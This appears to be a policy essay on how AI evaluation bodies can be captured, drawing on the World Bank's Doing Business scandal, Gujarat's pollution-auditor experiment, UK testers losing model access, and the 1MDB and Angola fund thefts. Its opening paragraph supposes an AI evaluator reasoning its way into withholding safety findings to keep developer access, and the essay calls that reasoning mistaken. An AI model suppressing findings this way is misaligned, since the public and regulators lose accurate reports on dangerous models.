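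Even an evaluator that cares only about safety can reason its way into withholding findings, without anyone threatening it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds a flaw in a model and values publishing the finding at 10 points. It values access to the same developer's future models at 5 points a year for ten years, or 50 points. If publication brings a 20 per cent chance of losing that access, the expected loss is also 10 points, and at any higher risk the evaluator concludes that it should keep quiet. This reasoning is mistaken because it will lead the evaluator to keep quiet again next year, and access is worth 5 points a year only if the evaluator eventually acts on what it learns.

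Softened verdicts are also harder to catch than bad loans, which tend to end in default. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, the error may stand for years before anybody tries to build one with it.

### The World Bank's rankings

*Doing Business* was a yearly World Bank report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The governments in the ranking also own the bank, and in 2017 the bank was asking them for more capital.

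China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and from May 2017 its officials complained to the bank's leaders that this understated their reforms. On 11 October the office of the president, Jim Yong Kim, received a draft of the 2018 edition in which China had fallen to 85th. WilmerHale lawyers later reconstructed the next three weeks from emails, building access records and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), says that a manager had already approved the text for printing when Kim's aides asked the team what would happen if Hong Kong's figures counted towards China's, a change that would have raised China to 70th.

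Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, took over on 18 October and ruled out using Hong Kong for political reasons. The team next considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised competing countries too. The senior research director advised publishing the real numbers with an explanation. Instead, a few managers worked with Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped found the report, to find figures that were open to some reasonable doubt and could be changed without affecting other countries' results. They changed three, and China again ranked 78th.

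The 2020 edition contained further changes, all made while Djankov was in charge of the research.

| Edition | Country | What the team changed | Result | Probable reason, according to the investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | More credit for a law on secured lending, and less time to comply with regulations | 78th instead of 85th | The bank wanted China's support for its capital increase |
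| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | An extra point for legal rights, and less time to comply with a new tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country | Its importance to the bank, including large contracts for advice |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Less time to comply with a similar tax | No change in rank | A side effect of the Saudi change |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out, and a new method brought in early | Dropped off the list of most improved countries | Djankov did not believe the reforms were real |

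In the Chinese case, the pressure on the team came from the bank's own leaders, and the investigators did not accuse any Chinese official of impropriety. The leaders had to keep the shareholders happy, and they outranked the people who compiled the data. An AI evaluator could face the same pressure from a minister who is courting a developer's investment, even if the developer never complains.

The Saudi case involved fees. The bank sold governments advice on improving the conditions it ranked, so a client's rise in the rankings made the advice look worth buying. Djankov had also told an audience in Saudi Arabia in January 2019 that the country would make large gains. The changes that hurt Azerbaijan had nothing to do with dependence. But the team had few written rules about late changes, so it was hard for staff to object to any of them.

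Several people involved dispute this account. Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the investigation ended, and Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The fund's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, judged the evidence inconclusive and kept her in the job. Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, though the investigators had an email in which he praised the changes and told the team to publish. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered anything, and Kim suggested his aides might have misread a request for information.

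Staff reported the changes to the research managers only in June 2020, after Djankov had left and two years and eight months after the 2018 edition came out. Team members told the investigators that they had feared for their jobs, and some consultants on short contracts had feared losing the right to live in the United States. Djankov had said at a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would learn of any complaint. The bank announced the problem in August 2020 and paused the report (World Bank, *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). In December it published corrections for the four countries (World Bank, *Statement December 16, 2020*, 2020). It hired the outside lawyers in January 2021, and in September, the day after they submitted their findings, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report.

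The lawyers recommended, among other things, keeping the rankings inside the team until they were final. Kim's office saw China's draft rank 20 days before publication, early enough to change it. AI evaluators have a good reason to show developers their findings early, since a developer may need time to fix a flaw. But the evaluators could share the details of the flaw without sharing the wording of the verdict.

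### Auditors in Gujarat

The World Bank case can't show how much of the distortion would have disappeared if the bank had not needed its shareholders. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer, because researchers changed whom the evaluators depended on and measured what happened to their findings.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reported to the state's pollution control board. An auditing team could take at most 15 factories, an audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who cheated. Yet factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around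 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers allocated auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
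- A central pool paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

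The researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had put 73 per cent of those factories just under the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range, while 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

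Under the reformed system that share fell to about 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, while rechecks found 14 per cent there.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the board saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty factories in the comparison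 group also increase the average effect. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

All four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory can get around a fixed fee by paying the auditor on the side unless somebody rechecks the readings, and rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients.

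The evidence comes from one industry-heavy state, but the problem extends beyond it. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Gujarat's pollution board approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. The delay occurred even though the board had helped to run the experiment and had seen the results.

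### The auditors in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The dates for these commitments followed in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

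In the feature that matters most, who chooses the auditor, this is the old Gujarat system.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The company |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody, under the commitments announced so far |
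| Penalty for failing | Fines, closure or loss of power and water | The same | None |

The comparison may be too harsh on the companies. Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a document that nobody expected to read. An auditor of a leading AI developer will work under intense public attention, and an auditor that approved a model shortly before a disaster might never find another client. The accord's internal safety teams and board committees could also catch problems that an outsider would miss.

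On the other hand, an AI auditor may depend on each client more than a Gujarat auditor did. A Gujarat team with 15 factories paying equal fees lost a fifteenth of its income if one left. An AI auditor working for all six signatories on the same terms would lose a sixth, and one working for a single developer would lose all of it. AI audits are also harder to check. A factory's chimney emits a definite quantity of dust, which two competent people can measure separately, but they may disagree about what counts as adequate control of an AI agent.

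The six companies could still copy much of the Gujarat design. They could pay into a common fund, and a public body could set the fees and assign auditors at random. Random assignment would need some exceptions for conflicts of interest and trade secrets. Rechecking a fifth of whole audits would work poorly, because with only six audits a year, about one year in four would have no recheck at all (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A better approach would be for a second team to repeat a few randomly chosen tests from every audit on the same version of the model.

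Honest audits would also need to have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had a regulator to fear, but a company that signed a voluntary accord can receive a bad report and carry on as before. The White House is considering whether to make the accord's terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does so without changing who hires the auditors, companies will have more to lose from a bad report and so more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

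### How Britain lost access to new models

The British AI Security Institute charges developers no fees and has one of the largest budgets of any body of its kind. But it has no legal powers, so it still depends on developers for access, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend on their government as well.

Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*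 that the institute would not get these models to test either.

On 24 September, Politico explained why. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said the request was made because they were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If the policy did cover earlier models, it had not kept British testers away from Anthropic's.

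On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, and The Straits Times relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That was 17 days after Politico's story, the length usually given for the interruption. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at least a month.

The White House's request had a reasonable purpose, which was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous until those flaws are fixed. That reasoning applies to Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use. It is much weaker for models that had already launched, because withholding a model from a friendly government's laboratory protects little once customers have it.

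Nobody has shown that the institute softened a finding to regain its access, and the White House, not the developers, cut that access off. But British ministers learned from the episode how much access matters and who can remove it. If the institute's next report embarrassed an American company that the White House favoured, an official in London might well ask whether to delay it, and outsiders would see only that it came out a little late.

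A British law compelling access would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal reason to refuse the White House, but it would have helped less than its supporters might hope. Washington can respond with orders of its own, and earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Companies facing conflicting orders from the two governments could have delayed their British launches.

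### People who move between developers and government

Evaluators also depend on developers for people and ideas, which is harder to measure. In the best-known study of capture in American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems officials pay attention to, 13 mentioned ordinary lobbying, 10 influence over academics, and nine control of information. The interviewees mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They were giving opinions about what could happen or was happening, before the Trump administration redirected the American centre, so the study is better as a list of ways capture can happen than as a measure of how much each one matters.

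Since then people have moved between the institutes and AI companies in both directions. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who had founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. None of these moves is evidence of a favour, and Sunak was no longer in office. But evaluators who see colleagues and founders go to work for AI companies can guess that they too could get good jobs there.

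That expectation doesn't always make officials lenient. Developers hire people to find weaknesses in their models, so a tester who has been thorough may get a better offer. The risk of leniency is greater for a senior official who decides what to publish, because a developer may value that person's discretion more than their technical skill. The examiner who left the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to work for the lawyers behind a loan he had supported was an extreme case, and Congress learned of it only because senators went through the loans one by one.

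A ban on such moves would make recruitment harder. The British institute has drawn leading technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and fewer would come if they could not go back. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company whose models they have tested, and listing job moves in a public register, would deter fewer people. The register would also let researchers count the moves instead of relying on a few well-known cases.

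### What close ties have bought

The strongest argument for voluntary access is speed. In May 2024, six months after its founding, the British institute was describing tests of leading models. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under it was due to begin in August 2026. If Britain had waited for a law before testing anything, it might have missed several generations of models, and Parliament would have written the law before anyone in government knew how to test a model.

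The access has also helped the British institute find dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since free expert testing is useful and a government that feels informed may regulate less. Those reasons make the arrangement fairly durable in ordinary times, but much less so when a test threatens to delay an expensive release, which is when the public most needs the result.

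Testers also learn from developers' engineers. A model may fail a dangerous task only because the tester gave it the wrong tools or instructions, and its developers are often the first to notice. An evaluator that refused all contact with them could easily declare a dangerous model safe. Compulsory powers would not replace this help, because a law that forces a company to hand over a model can't make its engineers generous with their time.

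Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted AI testers and work on underdeveloped subjects, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Much of that research would not need developers' permission. Supporting British testing firms has a drawback, which the World Bank's history illustrates. The government hopes that AI assurance will be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030, and an institute with a stake in that growth would find it awkward to report that the firms it had helped were passing unsafe models.

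## Corruption: 1MDB and Angola's sovereign fund

Corruption is the use of public office for private gain. A captured development bank still makes loans and a timid evaluator still runs tests, but in the worst cases of corruption, an institution's official purpose is only a pretext for moving its money.

The best-documented case is 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state-owned company meant to bring foreign investment to Malaysia. The US Department of Justice alleges in *U.S. Seeks to Recover Approximately $540 Million Obtained From Corruption* that officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. That figure comes from lawsuits to seize property bought with the money, but courts in several countries have since convicted people who took part.

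### A company that answered to one man

1MDB began in February 2009 as an investment company for the Malaysian state of Terengganu. It raised 5 billion ringgit (about $1.4 billion) by selling 30-year bonds guaranteed by the federal government. The finance ministry took the company over that summer, soon after Najib Razak became prime minister, and renamed it 1MDB in September. Unlike the Norwegian and Irish funds, it was funded by debt rather than savings. One of its early advisers was Jho Low, a young financier who never held a formal post there. In March 2009 he sent an email, apparently relaying a journalist's questions, that included the objection that a fund run entirely on borrowed money puts taxpayers at risk.

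The company's articles of association contradicted each other. Article 75 left investment decisions to the board, but Article 117 required the prime minister's written approval for the company's deals (Malay Mail, 2015) and for hiring and firing at the top. The first chief executive, Shahrol Azral Ibrahim Halmi, told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that Article 117 protected the government once it had guaranteed the bonds (Malaysiakini's *Ex-CEO*). That is a respectable reason, since a guarantor wants a say in how the borrower spends the money.

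In practice Article 117 shut out the finance ministry, which owned all of 1MDB's shares. Ministry officials told the committee that 1MDB never sent them any reports or notice of an annual meeting, according to The Edge Markets. In March 2012 the ministry wrote to 1MDB's chairman, setting out the rules the ministry's other companies followed, but he never replied. The ministry could not remove Article 117 on its own, because changing it also required the prime minister's consent.

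Whether Najib ever used the power is disputed. The Star's *PM's approval in 1MDB's MAA Article 117 was never invoked, court told* (2020) reports Shahrol's testimony that nobody had invoked the clause and that the board had made every decision. But the judge who convicted Najib in December 2025 found that he "stood at the very apex of the decision-making process", DW reported. Even an unused veto can do harm if it gives everyone else a reason not to scrutinize decisions.

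### How the first $700 million left

The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020) describes the first theft almost hour by hour. In September 2009, 1MDB agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private Saudi oil company, which was to contribute energy rights in Turkmenistan and Argentina.

On 18 September the board sensibly asked whether an expert of 1MDB's own choosing could value PetroSaudi's assets, and whether PetroSaudi would put in cash too. Eight days later, at a special meeting that Low attended, it approved putting the $1 billion into the joint venture's bank account. Nobody told the directors that the contract would require the venture to pay PetroSaudi $700 million within two days of signing. The payment was supposed to repay a loan made to the venture three days before signing, when the venture had no bank account.

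Several banks noticed that something was wrong:

- BSI, a Swiss bank, refused to open the venture's account after learning that Low would get a commission. "I don't like the transaction at all!" one of its bankers wrote. The venture went to J.P. Morgan's Swiss bank instead and left out those details.
- Malaysia's central bank had to approve the transfer. It did so in the belief that the money was going to two accounts belonging to the joint venture.
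- Deutsche Bank's staff in Malaysia questioned the instructions, which gave account numbers without names. A 1MDB official told them that the $700 million was going to PetroSaudi and that 1MDB would not care if PetroSaudi wanted it sent to Timbuktu. The bank sent the money, and one of its compliance officers asked for the recipients' names nearly two hours later.
- RBS Coutts in Zurich, which received the money, held it until someone named the owner of the account. The owner was Good Star, a Seychelles company belonging to Low.

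1MDB's managers and Low told these last two banks different stories to get the payment through. The chief executive assured Deutsche Bank that PetroSaudi owned Good Star. Low gave Coutts a contract under which Good Star would invest the $700 million on 1MDB's behalf. Either bank could have exposed the lie by comparing explanations with the other, but each checked only its own paperwork. Coutts released the money on 2 October. Its staff still had doubts and asked to meet someone from 1MDB, so Low brought one of the managers who had arranged the payment.

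The next day, the board heard the false claim that $700 million had gone straight to PetroSaudi. It complained that it had not been consulted, told the managers not to deviate from its instructions again, and asked whether they could get the money back. They did not, and perhaps could not, and the chairman resigned that month. The Star's *PAC* (2016) reports that the Public Accounts Committee later concluded that managers had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information. Everything the directors knew came from the people deceiving them, and they were not especially negligent by the standards of company boards.

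### Three more rounds

The same group took more money three times after the PetroSaudi payments. The four sums in the Justice Department's complaint, when rounded, add up to the $4.5 billion.

| Years | Official purpose | Taken | Where it went | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Oil venture with PetroSaudi | $1.03 billion | Good Star | Board, central bank and commercial banks, all misinformed |
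| 2012 | Two bond issues guaranteed by IPIC, an Abu Dhabi state fund | $1.37 billion | A shell company named after Aabar, IPIC's subsidiary | IPIC, whose managing director was a director of the shell company |
| 2013 | Bond issue for a venture with Aabar | $1.26 billion | A Singapore account in the name of Low's associate | 1MDB's general counsel, who could sign on the account |
| 2014 | Bank loan to buy out Aabar's options | $0.85 billion | Two shell companies named after Aabar | The lending banks, and 1MDB's auditors |

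By 2012 the thieves no longer had to fool everyone, because some of the people who should have objected were taking part. Goldman Sachs arranged all three of 1MDB's bond issues, which raised $6.5 billion, and earned about $600 million in fees, or 9 per cent. Governments usually pay a small fraction of that. The size of the fee should have made Goldman's managers suspicious, but it also gave them a reason to approve the deals.

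The 2014 round shows why theft on this scale tends to grow. According to the complaint, some of the stolen loan went through a chain of payments that made the PetroSaudi investment look profitable. Someone has to replace the missing money before the auditors look, and the easiest source of cash is another loan.

### Auditors, parliament and newspapers

In 2010, when most of 1MDB's money was still there, the finance ministry's most senior official wanted the auditor-general to examine the company. 1MDB declined, saying it had already hired the international audit firm KPMG. KPMG was its second auditor, after Ernst & Young, and Deloitte became its third. As in Gujarat, the company chose its own auditors. Malaysia's government later obtained settlements of about $80 million each from KPMG and Deloitte.

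Parliament was no more effective at overseeing 1MDB. When members asked about it, the finance ministry passed on answers that 1MDB had written and that ministry officials could not verify.

Journalists got much further because they had leaked documents and bank records that 1MDB's managers had not filtered. In July 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that almost $700 million had reached Najib's personal accounts. He denied taking money for personal gain, and his supporters described the sum as a Saudi donation. Within weeks he had replaced the attorney general and a deputy prime minister who had criticised his handling of the affair. The government suspended the publishing permits of *The Edge*, a business paper that had investigated 1MDB, and blocked the website Sarawak Report. The new attorney general cleared Najib in January 2016.

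The Public Accounts Committee reported that April. It wanted investigators to look into Shahrol and hardly mentioned Najib, as Fortune (2016) noted. It also recommended changing every reference to the prime minister in the company's articles to the finance minister. Najib was the finance minister as well. The auditor-general's report on 1MDB became an official secret, and its final version left out Low's presence at the board meeting of September 2009. (A court acquitted Najib in 2023 of ordering changes to it.)

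By the middle of 2016 the main facts were public and American prosecutors had filed their first lawsuits, but Najib was still in office. He lost power only when voters removed his coalition in May 2018. Reporters could expose the scandal with documents, but prosecutors in Malaysia could not punish those responsible without a prime minister who would let them work.

### Convictions and settlements

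In July 2020, a Malaysian court sentenced Najib to 12 years in prison over money from SRC International, a former 1MDB subsidiary. By then the government that had charged him had fallen, and its successor relied on his party's support (Fortune, 2020). The verdict is therefore fairly good evidence that the judges were independent.

The later easing of Najib's sentence is less encouraging. He went to prison in August 2022. The king halved his term in 2024, and in September 2026 the next king allowed him to serve the rest at home. Najib's party paid his 50 million ringgit fine, and on 10 November the High Court cleared the way for house arrest until August 2028, according to ABC News' *Malaysian high court clears final hurdle for former Prime Minister Najib's transfer* (2026).

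On 26 December 2025 Najib was convicted of four counts of abuse of power and 21 of money laundering in the larger case, over 1MDB itself. The judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him 11.4 billion ringgit, about $2.8 billion (International IDEA's *Malaysia* (2025)). The prison term begins when his house arrest ends. Najib denies wrongdoing, says that others misled him, and is appealing. On 2 December 2026 the Court of Appeal gave him another 90 days to file his appeal petition, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026).

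Low also denies wrongdoing and has never stood trial. He has asked President Trump for clemency, but he was not among the people pardoned for Independence Day in July 2026 (Malaysiakini's *No Trump pardon for Jho Low as US Independence Day fete ends* (2026)). In 2022, 1MDB won a $3.7 billion judgment against him and his father without a trial. It wants that judgment set aside so that it can seek wider remedies in a full trial. In October, an appeal court told a new judge to consider that request (AsiaOne's *Court of Appeal revives 1MDB bid to challenge US$3.7b judgment* (2026)).

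In 2020 Goldman Sachs agreed to give Malaysia $2.5 billion in cash over 1MDB and guaranteed that Malaysia would recover another $1.4 billion in assets. An American court sentenced Roger Ng, a former Goldman banker, to ten years in prison. His superior, Tim Leissner, who pleaded guilty and testified against him, received two years.

### Angola's fund and the central bank's $500 million

Angola launched its sovereign wealth fund, the Fundo Soberano de Angola, in October 2012 with about $5 billion of oil money. President José Eduardo dos Santos, who had ruled since 1979, put his son José Filomeno on the board and made him chairman the following year. Most of the money went to Quantum Global, an investment firm run by the son's friend and business associate Jean-Claude Bastos de Morais.

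None of this required false documents. The fund published audited accounts and scored well on a common transparency index, and its manager was publicly known. But the accounts could not show whether the manager had won the job on merit. In November 2017 the Paradise Papers, a leak of files from offshore law firms, showed that Bastos's companies had earned tens of millions of dollars in fees and that the fund had invested in projects in which he had an interest, including a planned port.

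João Lourenço had succeeded dos Santos as president that September. He dismissed dos Santos's son as chairman of the fund in January 2018, and the fund went to court abroad. A London judge froze $3 billion of assets but lifted the order a few months later, after finding that the fund had not disclosed facts it should have. Angola arrested Bastos in September 2018. He went free in March 2019 under a settlement that gave the fund back control of the assets, which Angolan prosecutors valued at more than $3 billion.

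"Recovered" is slightly misleading, because the state took back the management of its own investments, some of them in hotels, land and a port that might be hard to sell for what the fund had paid. No court determined how much the fund had lost or found that anybody had stolen from it, and Bastos denied wrongdoing.

José Filomeno dos Santos was convicted over a different sum, the $500 million that Angola's central bank sent to a company's account in London in 2017, shortly before his father left office. The transfer was supposedly the first step towards a $30 billion investment fund. British authorities froze the money and it went back to Angola. In August 2020 Angola's Supreme Court sentenced dos Santos to five years for fraud and influence peddling, and the former central bank governor to eight. The Constitutional Court ruled in April 2024 that the proceedings had violated the defendants'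 rights, and Lourenço pardoned dos Santos that December. The Supreme Court was not asked to decide whether he looted the sovereign fund, though people often cite the conviction as proof that he did.

In both countries, serious action came only after the ruler left power, nine years after the first theft in Malaysia and about five years after the fund's launch in Angola. New rulers also have their own reasons to pursue the old ones. Lourenço was weakening a family that still had a hold on the ruling party and the economy. The English judge's finding also shows that a government with a good cause can present it badly.

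### Estimating theft from bank deposits

We can't judge how common theft is from two notorious funds. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, estimated it without relying on anyone being caught. For 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid between 1990 and 2010, they compared the aid paid out each quarter with changes in the money that people and companies from each country held in foreign banks, using figures that banks report to the Bank for International Settlements. If elites were stealing the aid, deposits should rise in places known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg, and not in ordinary financial centres such as Germany.

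The study found that in a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its GDP, its deposits in havens grew by about 3.4 per cent, while its deposits elsewhere did not change noticeably. On average, about 7.5 cents of each aid dollar seemed to end up in a haven, rising to around 15 cents in the seven countries that relied on aid most.

They acknowledged that some of the money may have belonged to contractors who had earned it honestly and banked it abroad, because the deposit figures are national totals without names. A crisis could also bring in aid and drive out private money, though the result held after controlling for wars, disasters and financial crises. On the other hand, the method misses stolen money that was spent on property or luxury goods, or that stayed in the country. As a rough comparison, the $4.5 billion taken from 1MDB equals about two-fifths of the $11 billion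 it owed by 2016. Losses that large are probably rare, but leaks of several per cent are probably not unusual where controls are weak.

### What an AI body has to sell

An AI evaluation body spends most of its budget on salaries, which are hard to steal. But an official could sell other things, most of which the body would still have after the sale.

| What an official could sell | Likely buyer | Independent record |
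|---|---|---|
| Test results before publication | Share traders, rival developers | Stock exchange data |
| A favourable verdict or certificate | The developer under test | None, unless someone repeats the test |
| Contracts for testing and equipment | Suppliers and middlemen | Bids, invoices and bank payments |
| Computing power | Anyone who rents chips | Usage logs |
| Access to unreleased models | Criminals, foreign intelligence services | The developer's logs |

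If a listed developer's shares fell 5 per cent when a government reported a dangerous flaw in its model, an official who had shorted $2 million of the shares the day before would make about $100,000. Selling a favourable verdict could bring in far more. If a short delay costs a developer $200 million, a bribe of 1 per cent of that is $2 million, or 13 years' pay for an official on $150,000. Chips are less tempting, but if a thousand of them stood idle half the time, renting them out during those hours at $2 an hour each would bring in nearly $9 million a year.

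The American and British bodies currently have little reason to fear that developers will bribe their officials for good results, because neither body can stop a release. That would change if governments required models to pass an evaluation before release. Developers gain more from bribing officials as an evaluator's powers grow, so new powers should come with new checks on the people who use them. Nobody has publicly accused an official at either body of taking bribes.

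Ordinary controls on contracts and equipment would carry over to AI bodies almost unchanged. An auditor-general can compare bids, trace invoices and count chips, provided the body cannot refuse the audit, as 1MDB did. Governments tend to spend new AI money in a hurry. Part of the British Budget's £500 million will go through suppliers, and an unexplained middleman there would be as good a warning sign as Good Star was in Zurich.

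No bank handles access to AI models, but a developer's logs could help expose misuse in a similar way. They record who used a model, when, and for what, and officials at the evaluator can't alter them. If a tester spent a weekend asking an unreleased model to find flaws in banking software, those requests would appear in the logs. But a developer reading the logs would also learn how the evaluator runs its tests, and might use that to prepare for them. To avoid this, an outside inspector could hold the logs and open them only after a complaint.

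Corruption is harder to detect in an institution's verdicts on AI models than in its spending, because verdicts leave no accounts to audit. The people who stole from 1MDB had to move the money through banks in several countries, and those banks' records were eventually used to convict people. American prosecutors had jurisdiction largely because the payments passed through American banks. If an official softens a finding about a model in return for a promised job, no money moves at the time, and a national auditor could correctly approve that year's accounts. Only a second test of the same model would reveal the change, so Gujarat's rechecks are a better guide here than Malaysian company law.

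1MDB's board asked the right questions but got its answers from the people it was questioning. The board of an AI body could avoid this by asking the testers directly and seeing their raw results. It could also have the power to send findings to parliament without first asking a minister. If findings needed one politician's approval before release, the AI body would have its own version of 1MDB's Article 117, and an unwritten rule would have much the same effect.

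## Conflicting duties and the neglect of results nobody can see

An official can neglect the search for rare dangers simply because they have other work whose results a minister can count, even if they take no bribes and fear no one.

### Why counted work wins

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a debate over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and good writing, which the test did not measure.

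In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has limited attention, so each hour spent on one task makes an hour on another harder. The employer can pay a bonus only for what it can measure. If it pays a bonus for the first task but not the second, the worker gains by moving hours to the first until none are left for the second. Under a fixed wage, people still do a fair amount of work, because most of them don't mind working up to a point. They gain nothing by favouring either task, so they will divide their time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay no bonus, however well it can measure the other task.

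Civil servants already get fixed salaries, but they are also rewarded through promotions, praise and next year's budget. These rewards tend to follow what superiors can see, so fixed pay alone doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose an AI evaluation body has 100 staff-days a quarter (the numbers are invented). It spends 50 on published reports, at five days each, and 50 searching for rare catastrophic failures. Each day of searching has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, so the searchers find nothing in about four years out of five (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The director wants to show parliament more reports, and every quarter moves another 10 days from searching to reports.

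| | At the start | Five quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| Days on reports | 50 | 100 |
| Days on the search | 50 | 0 |
| Reports published each quarter | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of finding a failure each quarter | About 5 per cent | None |
| Total value, if one find is worth 500 reports | 35 reports | 20 reports |

The director can truthfully say that output has doubled. The body's work is worth about 40 per cent less to the public, but outsiders cannot tell, because the body usually found nothing before.

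In the model, if the employer can measure counted work exactly, the best reward for a day of it is *v* − *d* × *u*. Here *v* is the value of another day of counted work, *u* is the value of another day of uncounted work, and *d* is the number of uncounted days that each extra counted day displaces. In the example, *v* is 0.2 reports and *u* is 0.5. If staff write the extra reports entirely in time taken from the search, *d* is 1 and the formula gives −0.3, so the body should discourage report-writing. If they write them mostly in spare hours and *d* is 0.2, a small reward of 0.1 makes sense. If writing reports makes the search easier, *d* is negative, and the reward should be higher than the reports' own value. Much of the dispute about combining safety with other duties is about the size of *d*.

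An employer who cannot reward a task because its results are hard to measure can still forbid the worker to do other things, or give the easily measured work to somebody else. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested that the first option explains many of the rigid rules in bureaucracies. For the second, they modelled an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical workers, and found that one should get all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the rest. This result is the theoretical case for a separate safety regulator. But they were writing about jobs within a firm, and much of their evidence was about salespeople. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents in districts where it was hard to measure each person's sales.

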